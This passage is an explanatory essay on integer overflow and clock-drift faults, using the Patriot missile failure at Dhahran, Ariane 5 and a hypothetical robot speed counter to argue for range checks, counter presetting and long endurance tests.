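The Patriot was also being used outside the conditions it was designed for. Its designers expected it to track aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour and to operate for only a few hours at one site. After four hours, the same mismatch between clock conversions would have displaced the range gate by 9 metres for an aircraft at that speed. At Dhahran, the target was 2.5 times as fast and the system had been running 25 times as long, so the displacement was more than 60 times as large.

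A newly trained policy can produce values outside the old range even if the surrounding code stays the same. Suppose a robot stores motor speed as a signed 16-bit count of hundredths of a radian per second. The old controller never exceeded 150 radians per second, well below the limit of 327.67. A new policy reaches 340, and the stored value wraps from 34,000 to −31,536. The robot's safety check then receives a speed of about −315 radians per second, which it would pass if it only limited forward speed. The program should check that the speed is in range before converting it to an integer, using a comparison that also rejects NaN.

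Someone also has to decide what the system does after each possible overflow. The Ariane board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates instead of shutting down. An identical backup unit protects against a broken part but not against a software fault that both units share. Starting redundant units at different times would keep time-based counters from overflowing at the same time, but it wouldn't have helped Ariane 5, where the error depended on the rocket's motion.

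### Testing beyond the longest planned run

Testers can see what a counter does when it overflows by starting it a few minutes before its limit instead of waiting 248 days. The Linux kernel does this on every boot, setting its 32-bit tick counter to wrap after five minutes so that faults appear early. Presetting a counter also exposes drift that depends only on the clock. If testers had set the Patriot's count to 3,600,000 and then simulated a Scud, they would have seen the shifted range gate without running the system for 100 hours.

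Presetting one counter won't reveal errors that build up elsewhere, such as in a running total, so the system also needs a real endurance test, like the one the Army ran on the Patriot after the war. The test should compare clocks and totals with an independent record, because a system can keep running normally while its errors grow.

A test that lasts a fixed multiple of the planned running time may be too short. The Patriot's designers planned for a few hours in one place, so a test of twice that length could easily have ended before the 20-hour limit. If nothing stops operators from running a system for longer than planned, testers should continue until the error exceeds its permitted size or a calculation shows that it can't within the system's lifetime. If the error limits how long the system can run, the manual should give that limit in hours, and the system should warn its operators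 before they reach it.
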